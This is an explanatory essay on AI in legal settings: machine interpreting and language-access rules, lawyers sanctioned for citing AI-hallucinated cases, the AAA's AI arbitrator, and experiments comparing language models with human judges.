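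The Justice Department memo gave little detail about how agencies should handle the risks of AI, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). The government's own guide to translation technology advises keeping a human translator involved. The Attorney General did ask for accurate translation of "mission critical" information, with a note making clear that the English version is authoritative. That note does not protect someone who cannot read English, and it leaves them to bear the risk of a mistranslation that the agency chose not to pay someone to check.

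The order and the memo address federal agencies. In *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*, the National Health Law Program stressed that they did not change the obligations of hospitals and other recipients of federal funds. Some of these obligations come from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Regulators had long treated an English-only service as possible discrimination because of its effects, whatever the provider intended. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2024, for example, the Department of Justice negotiated with a Wisconsin sheriff's office over translating the warnings police give when they arrest people.

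The department removed liability for unintended effects from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025, as it explained in the Federal Register (2025). HHS did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect and without inviting public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The constitutional right to understand one's own trial does not depend on these regulations, but a sheriff who relies on a poor translation app now has less reason to fear a federal investigation.

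The hospital rule is based on a separate provision, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. In October 2025 a court struck down parts of the rule concerning gender identity, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the rest remains in force. The requirement for human review was still in the published text on 20 July 2026. How strictly HHS will enforce it is less certain, because the department is withdrawing from the broader view of discrimination that had supported language services. A House bill, the *Language Access for All Act of 2026*, would make federal agencies' duty to provide meaningful access statutory, so a president could not revoke it by order.

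### Interpreting without intelligence

All these rules are based on the assumption that machines should be measured against a qualified person. Claudio Fantinuoli, who studies interpreting at the University of Mainz, thinks this assumption will not last. He applies Floridi's idea of agency without intelligence to speech, and expects interpreting machines to succeed by quite different means from people, as chess programs have. For him, the important question is whether machines, with suitable safeguards, can reliably produce results that meet people's needs.

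His main opponents hold that a machine cannot interpret at all, however good its output. Franz Pöchhacker, for instance, argues that interpreting requires agency, a body and presence in the situation. This may be defensible as a definition, but a patient has little reason to care about it. If she must stop taking a blood thinner before surgery, she needs an accurate translation of that instruction, and an interpreter's understanding of the situation will not help her if he gets the drug wrong.

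Fantinuoli predicts that machines will match human interpreters, but he reports no experiment showing that they do. He wrote in 2025 that machines were far from the best human interpreters, and that in the short term they might equal competent ones only in certain language pairs and in well-defined, predictable settings. The unsolved problems he lists include background noise, overlapping speech and unfamiliar accents, which are all common in an emergency department. But he warns against judging a technology only by its current faults, and the rapid progress of AI since then supports him.

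Machine interpreting is hard to judge by its results because a doctor and patient may both wrongly believe that the patient understood. Somebody who knows both languages has to check a sample of recordings, so an institution that judges its machines by outcome still needs to employ people who can interpret.

Fantinuoli suggests seven considerations that may decide where people keep the work even if machines match them: trust and accountability, flexible and ethical judgment, physical presence, symbolic value, resilience when conditions break down, how the profession adapts, and regulation. They are not equally strong. Resilience is part of doing the job well, so a machine that lacked it would not have matched a person. Regulation can settle who does the work, but legislators need some other reason to decide what to regulate.

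An interpreter's use of judgment can be a reason to prefer either a human or a machine, depending on the situation. Fantinuoli notes that professional interpreters sometimes explain, reframe or leave out what a speaker said to prevent a misunderstanding or preserve a relationship. In a hospital, this can help a frightened patient. In a courtroom, making a witness's hesitant or contradictory answer sound clearer could mislead the jury, so a machine that translates more literally might be fairer. But an important advantage of a human interpreter in a trial is being able to tell the judge when a defendant seems to have misunderstood a question.

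Accountability is a stronger reason, although it does not always require a human interpreter. Interpreters owe duties of confidentiality and can be liable for their work. A hospital or court that replaces them with software could answer for the software's errors instead, as the council had to in *Woodland*, but it could not easily replace the interpreter as a witness. If a patient later denies having agreed to an operation, an interpreter can describe how she responded. A recording would capture her words and might be more reliable than anyone's memory, so the advantage of having an interpreter as a witness depends on whether the institution keeps recordings.

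Better technology can do least to replace a human interpreter's physical presence and symbolic value. Fantinuoli illustrates symbolic value with a head of state who takes a human interpreter as a mark of respect. An asylum seeker might feel the same about the interview that decides whether she can stay, and giving diplomats human interpreters but refugees an app would suggest to her that she mattered less. Some refugees, though, come from small communities and fear that a human interpreter will know their relatives or report on them. They may speak more freely to a machine, so applicants should have a say in the choice.

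### What happens when nobody is available

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and has about five million residents, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters, according to *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026). When no certified interpreter is available for a defendant there, it is more useful to compare a machine with the real alternatives, which may be a postponed hearing, interpretation by a bilingual relative or a hearing that the defendant does not follow.

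Whether machine translation should be compared with an interpreter or with no translation at all depends on whether the conversation can wait. If a court can use an app to tell a man in jail his next hearing date, that may well be better than telling him nothing. If the court wants him to plead guilty, it should wait for an interpreter, because a few days' delay is easier to repair than a conviction he did not understand. But waiting also keeps him in custody, so a judge might reasonably use software to arrange his release in the meantime. In an emergency department, a doctor may have only minutes, and then almost any tool that conveys "Are you allergic to penicillin?" is worth using.

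The languages with the fewest interpreters also tend to have the least training data, so software may be weakest where people need it most. A commercial service can at least transfer a conversation from software to a human interpreter. Pennic (2026) reports in *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI to Pair Autonomous Language Models* that Equiti, an American company, bought an AI interpreting firm in October 2026 to combine immediate machine interpreting with a human network that covers more than 250 languages. Such an arrangement would be safer if patients could ask for a person at any point, in their own language, and if the company did not make more money by keeping them on the machine.

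A shortage of interpreters can also result from an institution's own decisions. Austin attributes Cook County's difficulty in recruiting and keeping interpreters partly to low pay, stressful conditions and the psychological toll of the work. If the county installs an app because it has too few interpreters, it will have less reason to raise their pay, and almost every hearing could end up with no interpreter available. Maartje De Meulder, who contributed to the *Language and Law* issue, fears that deaf people's hard-won rights to language access may similarly erode as institutions adopt AI tools.

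Courts and hospitals could guard against this by recording each time they used a machine because they could not find an interpreter. They would note the language needed, how long an interpreter would have taken to arrive, and whether a qualified interpreter later confirmed the conversation. After a year, they could see where using a machine had been unavoidable and where they could have hired somebody.

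## Lawyers who rely on AI for research and drafting

Judges can look up any case that a lawyer cites, but doing so every time would make courts much slower, so they trust lawyers to have checked. AI language models have made that trust harder to maintain, because a model asked for a precedent may invent one, with a plausible name, date and quotation. Such an invention is called a *hallucination*.

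The first well-known case of lawyers citing decisions invented by AI was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, lists a joint $5,000 penalty that Judge Kevin Castel imposed on the two lawyers and their firm in June 2023. Castel also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith mainly because the lawyers had stood by the decisions after others questioned them.

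### Two English cases

The leading English authority is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which deals with two cases together. In one, Frederick Ayinde challenged Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed his homelessness application. His barrister cited five cases that do not exist in the written grounds for the challenge. One of them, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that the Housing Act required the council to house him during the review, but the Act says that it "may".

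On 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor asked for copies of the five cases because he could not find them. Two weeks later, after searching again with a barrister's help, he wrote that they did not exist. Haringey Law Centre, the charity representing Ayinde, passed the letters to its own barrister, who never produced the cases. In March the centre sent a reply she had drafted, in which she dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The council had already given Ayinde somewhere to live when Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the centre and its barrister to pay the council £2,000 each.

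The barrister, who was still in training, denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The High Court thought she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The judges referred her to her regulator but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because the people responsible for training her might also have failed.

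In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He researched the law himself with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, and many of the others did not contain the quotations attributed to them. One fake decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who was reading the papers. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were false, since a fake judgment in Dias's name could never have deceived her. It still referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA).

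### The duty to check

The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty. The judges compared this duty with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. They also rejected a tribunal's suggestion that users could materially reduce the risk of wrong answers by telling the tool not to answer when unsure.

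Abbasi (2025) argues that the decision moves the debate past whether lawyers should be allowed to use generative AI at all. As with the hospital letters, a machine may do the task, but the lawyer still decides whether to rely on the result and is responsible for it.

Several people handled the false material in these two cases, but responsibility fell mostly on the lawyers who had put their names to the documents or sent them to the court. The court cleared the law centre's paralegal completely because she had passed every query to the barrister or to her supervising solicitor. It referred that solicitor to the SRA over his weak response to the council's letters and over whether he had made sure the barrister was competent. In the bank case, the client's apology did not help his solicitor. A barrister in that case had seen the documents and advised against the application without pointing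 out the fakes, but the court did not refer him because he had not put the material before it.

A lawyer's duty to check cases resembles the non-delegable duty in *Woodland*, but it is stricter. The council in *Woodland* could meet its duty by paying for a contractor's negligence. A lawyer who cites a fake case has still broken a professional duty even after paying the other side's costs, because the lawyer had to check the case before filing.

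It is less clear who or what must do the checking. The University of Alberta's *Selected Canadian Legal Decisions and Directives Regarding Generative AI* records that in *Ko v. Li*, an Ontario judge described a duty "to ensure human review" of AI-generated material and added that lawyers must read cases before citing them. The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, is more flexible, saying that the amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", in a passage quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Managing lawyers must also set clear policies on the use of AI.

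The flexible standard will probably last longer. Software can already confirm that a case exists faster than a person can, and without the lapses in attention that come with checking many citations, so requiring a person to repeat the search would add little. The lawyer's time is better spent reading the case to see whether it helps the client, which is also the task where an unchecked machine can do the most damage.

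Some courts have considered making lawyers certify that they have checked their work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered but declined to adopt a circuit-wide certificate, while the Ninth Circuit imposed certification for two years on a single firm it had sanctioned. A universal certificate may remind a careless lawyer to check, but lawyers could also sign it without reading it.

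### What the count includes

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The database covers decisions from dozens of countries in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. It also includes decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Most of the people involved had no lawyer, but a few entries concern experts, prosecutors or judges.

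The total can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many fakes went unnoticed. It also doesn't count punishments. Vaquill's October analysis of the database found 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which only 116 recorded a professional sanction. Among entries that gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline largely to better AI. Meanwhile, lawyers' use of AI has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The risk per filing has therefore probably fallen faster than the number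 of cases.

Part of the fall could also be because errors have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. A court clerk can discover in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find out that it has been misdescribed.

Warnings and small fines have not stopped some lawyers from submitting AI-generated errors to courts. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that an Alabama lawyer promised not to repeat the mistake, then cited non-existent cases at the end of the next sentence. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers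 removed fake cases from a brief but kept the statements of law those cases had supported. A federal court in Oregon called this a cover-up, and the sanctions totaled $110,204.

Regulators have also become stricter. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*. In May, the large firm Pinsent Masons and three of its solicitors were among those referred to the SRA, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026). Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations* reports that the European Court of Human Rights has barred a Romanian lawyer for two years over submissions with fabricated citations.

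The most serious English outcome so far concerns a registered foreign lawyer who used false AI citations while defending himself against disciplinary charges. Rose (2026) reports in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* that the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck him off. The published allegations were that he lacked integrity and undermined public trust (Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, 2026).

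### When the cases are real

Fake citations are the easiest AI errors to catch. Hicks describes research in which Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested AI-written briefs. In part of the test, the models could search real case law. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside.

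Suppose a tenant's lawyer has two defences to an eviction, that the notice was invalid and that the landlord failed to make repairs. An AI agent drafts a polished brief that argues the repairs defence but concedes that the notice was valid. Every case it cites exists and supports the point it is cited for. A lawyer who checks all the citations and signs has done what *Ayinde* explicitly requires, but the concession may still lose the tenant their home. Only somebody who knows the file is likely to notice the mistake. The general duty of competence covers it, but a regulator would find it much harder to prove than a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

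Specialised tools reduce these risks but do not remove them. UNC Law Library gives error rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools, though these figures come from older systems. If a tool answers 17% of questions wrongly and the errors are independent, a lawyer who asks it ten questions has an 84% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer. If the error rate falls to 2%, the chance is still 18%. Checking a long brief is therefore still necessary with a much better tool, but each check is less likely to find a mistake. That encourages automation bias, because people pay less attention when they rarely find mistakes.

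Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to find and read the relevant part of each case, the five citations in *Ayinde* would take less than an hour and the 45 in the bank case would take seven and a half hours. Confirming that the cases exist takes much less time. Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, has a free tool for looking up a citation, and software developers can use a related service to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. As Hicks points out, neither checks whether a case supports the argument.

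Lawyers would still need to check their work if chatbots were banned. Generative AI is now built into many public search tools, as an article in New Law Journal notes, so lawyers may use it unintentionally. Products sold specifically to lawyers also appear in Charlotin's database. In one appeal, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw, and the Sixth Circuit said the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

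### A law firm built around software

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield AI, a law firm whose software helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court in England and Wales. Named solicitors are accountable for what the software produces. The software needs the client's approval before it takes any step, and it does not propose case law, where hallucinations are most likely.

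These limits divide the work sensibly. A plumber who is owed £900 can confirm that the invoice is correct and unpaid, but cannot judge whether a claim form is legally sound, so the solicitors are responsible for that. The sums are also small, and many of these creditors would otherwise write off the debt because a solicitor would cost more than they could recover.

However, a creditor's approval is a weak safeguard for the customer who receives the claim, since the creditor may be mistaken. A customer who does not owe the money but ignores the letters may end up with a court judgment against them. When software makes claims cheap to file, the firm should therefore also monitor how many turn out to be wrong, including those that nobody defends.

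A firm that names accountable solicitors still has to decide how much of the output they should read. Reading every letter would be safest at first, but it would raise the price of a service that makes sense only if it is cheap. Sampling is reasonable once the firm has a good record, provided that its solicitors can stop the software and correct letters already sent. Supervision will be harder when agents delegate to other agents. Gabison and Xian expect that, under US law, a person whose agent picks other agents for parts of a job is more likely to face a claim for negligent supervision than for negligent selection. They also warn that an agent without clear instructions may not identify which information is too sensitive to pass on, which is a serious risk with clients' secrets.

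### Supervising people and supervising software

*Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* concerned how far a law firm may delegate work to its own staff. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorised people may conduct litigation, which includes starting a claim and taking it through the court. In *Mazur*, an unauthorised employee had handled a claim for unpaid legal fees. The High Court held in September 2025 that supervision by a solicitor did not entitle unauthorised employees to conduct litigation, although they could support a solicitor who was doing so. The ruling alarmed firms that relied on experienced but unauthorised staff, and the professional body for legal executives took the issue to the Court of Appeal.

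The disagreement is over who conducts the litigation when a solicitor supervises an employee. On one view, a solicitor who directs the employee and answers for the result is conducting the litigation through the employee, who has only been given tasks. The opposing view is that whoever makes the decisions in a case is conducting it, whatever the solicitor has agreed to answer for. On that view, Parliament reserved the work itself, so a solicitor's signature at the end is not enough.

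Neither view applies directly to software. The Act restricts what a "person" may do, and an AI agent is not a person, so it can neither hold an authorisation nor commit the offence of acting without one. A court would have to decide which person or firm was conducting the litigation. If a solicitor reads an AI draft and decides to file it, that is clearly the solicitor on either view. The answer is less clear if an agent decides when to sue, what to admit and whether to settle, while a solicitor looks at a weekly summary. The reasoning that stops a firm from leaving those decisions to an unauthorised employee, even a legal executive with twenty years' experience, would count against this arrangement too, because nobody authorised would be making them.

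### People without a lawyer

Strict rules about AI may fall hardest on people who cannot afford a lawyer. Vaquill counted 885 American entries concerning people who represented themselves. In the UK, 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers, according to provisional figures in Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. These numbers do not show that people without lawyers make more errors per filing, because nobody has counted the filings.

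In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn is not surprised that people rely on free or cheap AI where most cannot afford a lawyer, but she calls it a scandal that the tools have failed so many of them. For example, a woman appealing against a British tax penalty gave the tribunal nine invented decisions that a friend had supplied. She had never heard of the free websites where she could have checked them. Having no legal training, she reasonably asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's cases were genuine.

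The duty in *Ayinde* applies to lawyers, so it burdens these people only indirectly, by making legal help more expensive. Haringey Law Centre now checks every citation its barristers supply, which takes time away from other homeless clients. The High Court recognised that the charity was overstretched but thought professional standards mattered even more for vulnerable clients. The court's argument is persuasive in that case, because Ayinde could not have spotted the fake citations himself and five searches on a free website would have exposed them.

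Courts usually treat people without lawyers more leniently. A British trade mark appeal discussed by Keystone Law held that these litigants deserve much more latitude and should not be punished for honestly misunderstanding a case, but must not supply fabricated authorities. Exempting them completely would be unfair to their opponents, who may be equally poor and could waste days searching for cases that a chatbot invented.

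Requiring people who represent themselves to certify that every authority is genuine would burden them more than it burdens lawyers, because they would face penalties without having the means to comply. Courts could instead run the simplest check themselves, by having the filing system look up each citation and warn the person before accepting the document. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, considers automatic checking as a way to relieve the courts. With such a system, the woman with the tax penalty would have learned of the problem when she filed instead of at her hearing. The system should ask for a correction instead of rejecting the document, since it may not recognise an obscure but genuine case, and a rejected filing can mean a missed deadline.

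## AI as judge or arbitrator

In arbitration, both sides of a dispute agree to accept an outsider's decision, called an award, in private rather than go to court. Courts will usually enforce the award. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs such cases, launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The AAA had trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). The AAA has since opened the service to commercial disputes.

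### How a machine drafts an award

The AAA sets out the procedure in its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and on its web page *AI Arbitrator*:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, any arbitration follows the ordinary rules.
2. Each side submits its arguments and evidence, and checks that the AI has summarised them correctly.
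3. The AI writes a summary of the whole case with a timeline, and both sides can comment on it.
4. The AI sets out the key issues for a human arbitrator to review and edit. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can comment on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs it.

The arbitrator may step in earlier, but normally starts work after the AI has organised the dispute. The AI also picks the arbitrator from the AAA's list, although either party may object on grounds such as bias.

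The AAA stresses that a person always decides the outcome. However, its rules have the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", and an arbitrator who receives a fully drafted award may find it easier to sign than to reconsider. A law firm similarly writes on Mondaq that the safeguard depends on how actively arbitrators examine the case themselves. The parties cannot tell whether an arbitrator has done this, because the AAA never shows them the draft or the analysis of the issues. The AAA could reassure them by publishing how often its arbitrators change the winner or the amount awarded. It could also ask arbitrators to write down a provisional answer before they open the draft.

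In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. The arbitrator has responsibility in Hart's sense of a role, but not liability. Under the rules, the parties cannot sue the arbitrator or the AAA over the case, or call either to testify about it. After issuing the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. Immunity is normal for American arbitrators and protects them from angry losing parties, but it makes the quality of their review more important because the losing side can do little afterwards.

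The AAA's system had not produced an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides must agree to use it. The AAA advertises decisions 20–25% faster and savings of at least 35%, but it was already publishing those figures in October 2025, before the launch, so they cannot have come from finished cases. The scope for saving time also looks limited, because most of the waiting is for the parties and their lawyers. If both sides take all the time allowed, eight weeks pass before they comment on the AI's summary of the case, and the arbitrator then has only a week to issue the award.

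### Two withdrawn rulings

American judges have used AI with much less procedure. On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, ruled in a securities case. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about errors in the ruling. According to a summary of their letter by Senator Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, the judge had attributed quotations to the defendants that they denied making, quoted passages that do not appear in the decisions he cited, and reported that other courts had refused to dismiss cases they had dismissed.

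On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who had nothing to do with the dispute, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wingate withdrew the order after litigants pointed out the errors.

The judges later told Grassley that their staff had used AI. One of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. The other user was a law school intern, The Washington Times (2025) reports. Both judges had signed the rulings. Neither ruling had gone through the usual checks in the judge's office, Reuters reported in *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025), and both judges have since tightened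 their procedures.

The litigants found these mistakes because they knew the facts and could read the court's reasons. Subtler errors, such as giving too little weight to a good argument, would have been much harder to prove. The episode also complicates the idea that a human judge answers for a decision. American judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings, so nobody could sue Neals or Wingate, whereas the lawyers in *Mata* had to pay $5,000. But the two judges did explain what had happened and try to prevent it from happening again, which a program could not have done on its own.

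According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 that allows "the use of and experimentation with AI tools" and suggests that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

### One appeal, decided by judges and by GPT-4o

A clerk's careless use of a model reveals little about how well it would judge if a court used it carefully. Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge in *Judge AI* by giving it an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

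The experiment varied whether the case papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. An appeal court that applies the law strictly should respond to precedent and ignore the defendant's personality. GPT-4o did so, while the human judges responded to the sympathetic portrayal and not to precedent.

The comparison is less one-sided than it sounds. The 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, so only about eight decided each one. They were also applying the law of a foreign tribunal, whose precedents do not bind them in their daily work, and they might have given precedent more weight in an American case. The model's answers all came from one system and concerned one dispute, so running it many times is not like consulting many judges. The real case or the earlier experiment may also have been in its training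 data.

A *Washington Post* column, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the result shows either the fallibility of human judges or their "superior wisdom". Which of these it shows depends on the decision being made. A defendant's likability should not affect whether his conviction is found lawful, but remorse and a hard childhood are often legally relevant to the length of his sentence, and a judge who ignored them would be making a mistake. The experiment tested an appeal against conviction, so it doesn't show how GPT-4o would handle mercy in sentencing.

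### Sentences, jurors and newer models

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares the sentences given by versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. This is a benefit for defendants, because the length of a prison term should not depend on which judge hears the case.

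Consistency can also spread a mistake. If every court in a country used a model that was too harsh on burglars, it would harm all the burglars sentenced there, whereas a harsh judge harms only those who come before that judge. The researchers had no correct sentence to look up, so they measured accuracy against the judges' average. A model therefore scores well by agreeing with judges, including on any prejudice that most of them share.

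*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) similarly reports that people disagree with one another on legal questions much more than models do, even models from different companies. It adds that a model's uncertainty can be measured, so a court could decide when to distrust the model. The paper acknowledges that this needs more work, since two measures of confidence in an earlier study sharply disagreed. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between judges who have considered a case separately, because the models have probably learned from much of the same text.

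Models have biases of their own. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) opens with a study of Israeli parole boards, in which the chance of a favourable ruling fell from about 65% after a food break to nearly zero before the next one. Critics have since argued that the order of the cases explains much of this pattern. The paper tested models for two other biases, excessive regard for a victim's virtue and deference to prestige. It found the models modestly fairer than people, but more prone to the bias about victims. Results also differed between models and between runs of the same model, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer. The paper concluded that the models were not ready to assist judges.

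Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, asked 20 leading models to play jurors with different political outlooks and collected 432,000 decisions. Emotional appeals by the defendant could backfire, apparently because the simulated jurors took them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. A juror's assigned political outlook strongly affected the severity of the verdict. This is expected when models are told to play partisan jurors, but it also shows how much the verdict depends on the instructions. A court that used a model would therefore need to publish its instructions and let both sides challenge them.

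Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks every core ability a judge needs: the social skills to establish facts, the legal skills to assess them and the capacity to give reasons. The experiments on precedent make the claim about legal skill hard to maintain, and models will probably keep improving. Moor had treated a computer's competence at any given task as something to test, and so far the tests give Paar most support on fact-finding, because they supplied the facts in writing. The AAA avoids that problem by excluding cases with live witnesses. Posner himself said in an April 2026 lecture that models are unlikely to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

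### Laws that keep the decision with a person

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The same applies to similar tools in arbitration, but not to purely administrative ones, such as software that removes names from judgments. High-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Recital 61 adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". However, a recital explains the purpose of a law but does not create a duty by itself, and the Act's list of banned practices does not include automated judgments.

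The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, litigants depend mainly on national rules of procedure and, in civil cases, on Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which gives them a qualified right against purely automated decisions.

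Colombia's Constitutional Court held in ruling T-323 of 2024 that AI must not replace human reasoning in judging, and told the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines. The case involved a judge in Cartagena who had asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from fees for therapy and included its answers in his judgment. The Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot.

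In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because he had delegated his decision to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind. A care home provider had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health authority, and the arbitrator had dismissed the claim as too late. AI had invented every legal authority he cited. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court held that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a reasoned decision from that arbitrator personally. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator, who may well reach the same result. The court also said that minor citation errors would not always justify annulling an award.

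Both courts asked whether a person had made the decision, but neither had a reliable way to find out. Only the judge in Cartagena knows when he made up his mind. The arbitrator's delegation came to light because the citations were fake. With a better model, he could have delegated just as much of his reasoning without leaving a trace. As models improve, courts will find it harder to enforce the requirement that a person make the decision by examining the finished text. They may need records of what the decision maker read and wrote before consulting the AI.

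California's SB 574, signed on 30 September 2026, is stricter. An arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith (2026) read an earlier draft as ruling out the AAA's system in California arbitrations, and the final version keeps the sentence about delegation. The AAA can reply that its arbitrators delegate only the drafting, since they remain free to rewrite everything. But its own rules describe the AI's work as a preliminary decision, which makes that position harder to defend.

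The California law is oddly stricter on arbitrators, whom the parties agreed to use, than on judges, whom the parties cannot pick. Arbitrators face a flat ban, while for judges the law only requires the state's Judicial Council to revisit its existing standard on generative AI.

### What a litigant is owed

The philosopher John Tasioulas argues in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023) that discussions of AI judges focus too much on whether the output follows the law, when the process also matters. In his view, people should receive an explanation, the judge should be answerable for the decision, and judge and litigant should have a reciprocal relationship. He argues that replacing judges with machines has drawbacks that accuracy tests would not measure, though he does not conclude that machines may never replace them.

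Answerability varies a good deal among human judges. Neals and Wingate had to account for their mistakes in public. An AAA arbitrator who approves and signs a bad draft never has to account for it to the losing side. If answerability is the reason for wanting a person to decide, that person must sign the decision and also explain it to someone who can challenge it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. They base their case on democratic equality because they expect the argument that people catch machines' errors to weaken as technology improves. Unlike a machine, a judge who sends someone to prison has liberty to lose and could in principle be tried one day, and knowing this should make the judge take the decision seriously.

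This explains why a defendant might object even to a correct sentence from a machine. But a well-paid federal judge is very unlikely to face eviction or deportation, and may find either hard to imagine. It is also easier to see oneself in the defendant's place when the defendant is likeable, and in the war crimes experiment the judges treated the sympathetic defendant better although the law was the same. Defendants who seem strange or unpleasant gain least from a judge's fellow feeling, and they may most need a fair hearing.

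### Judging the output

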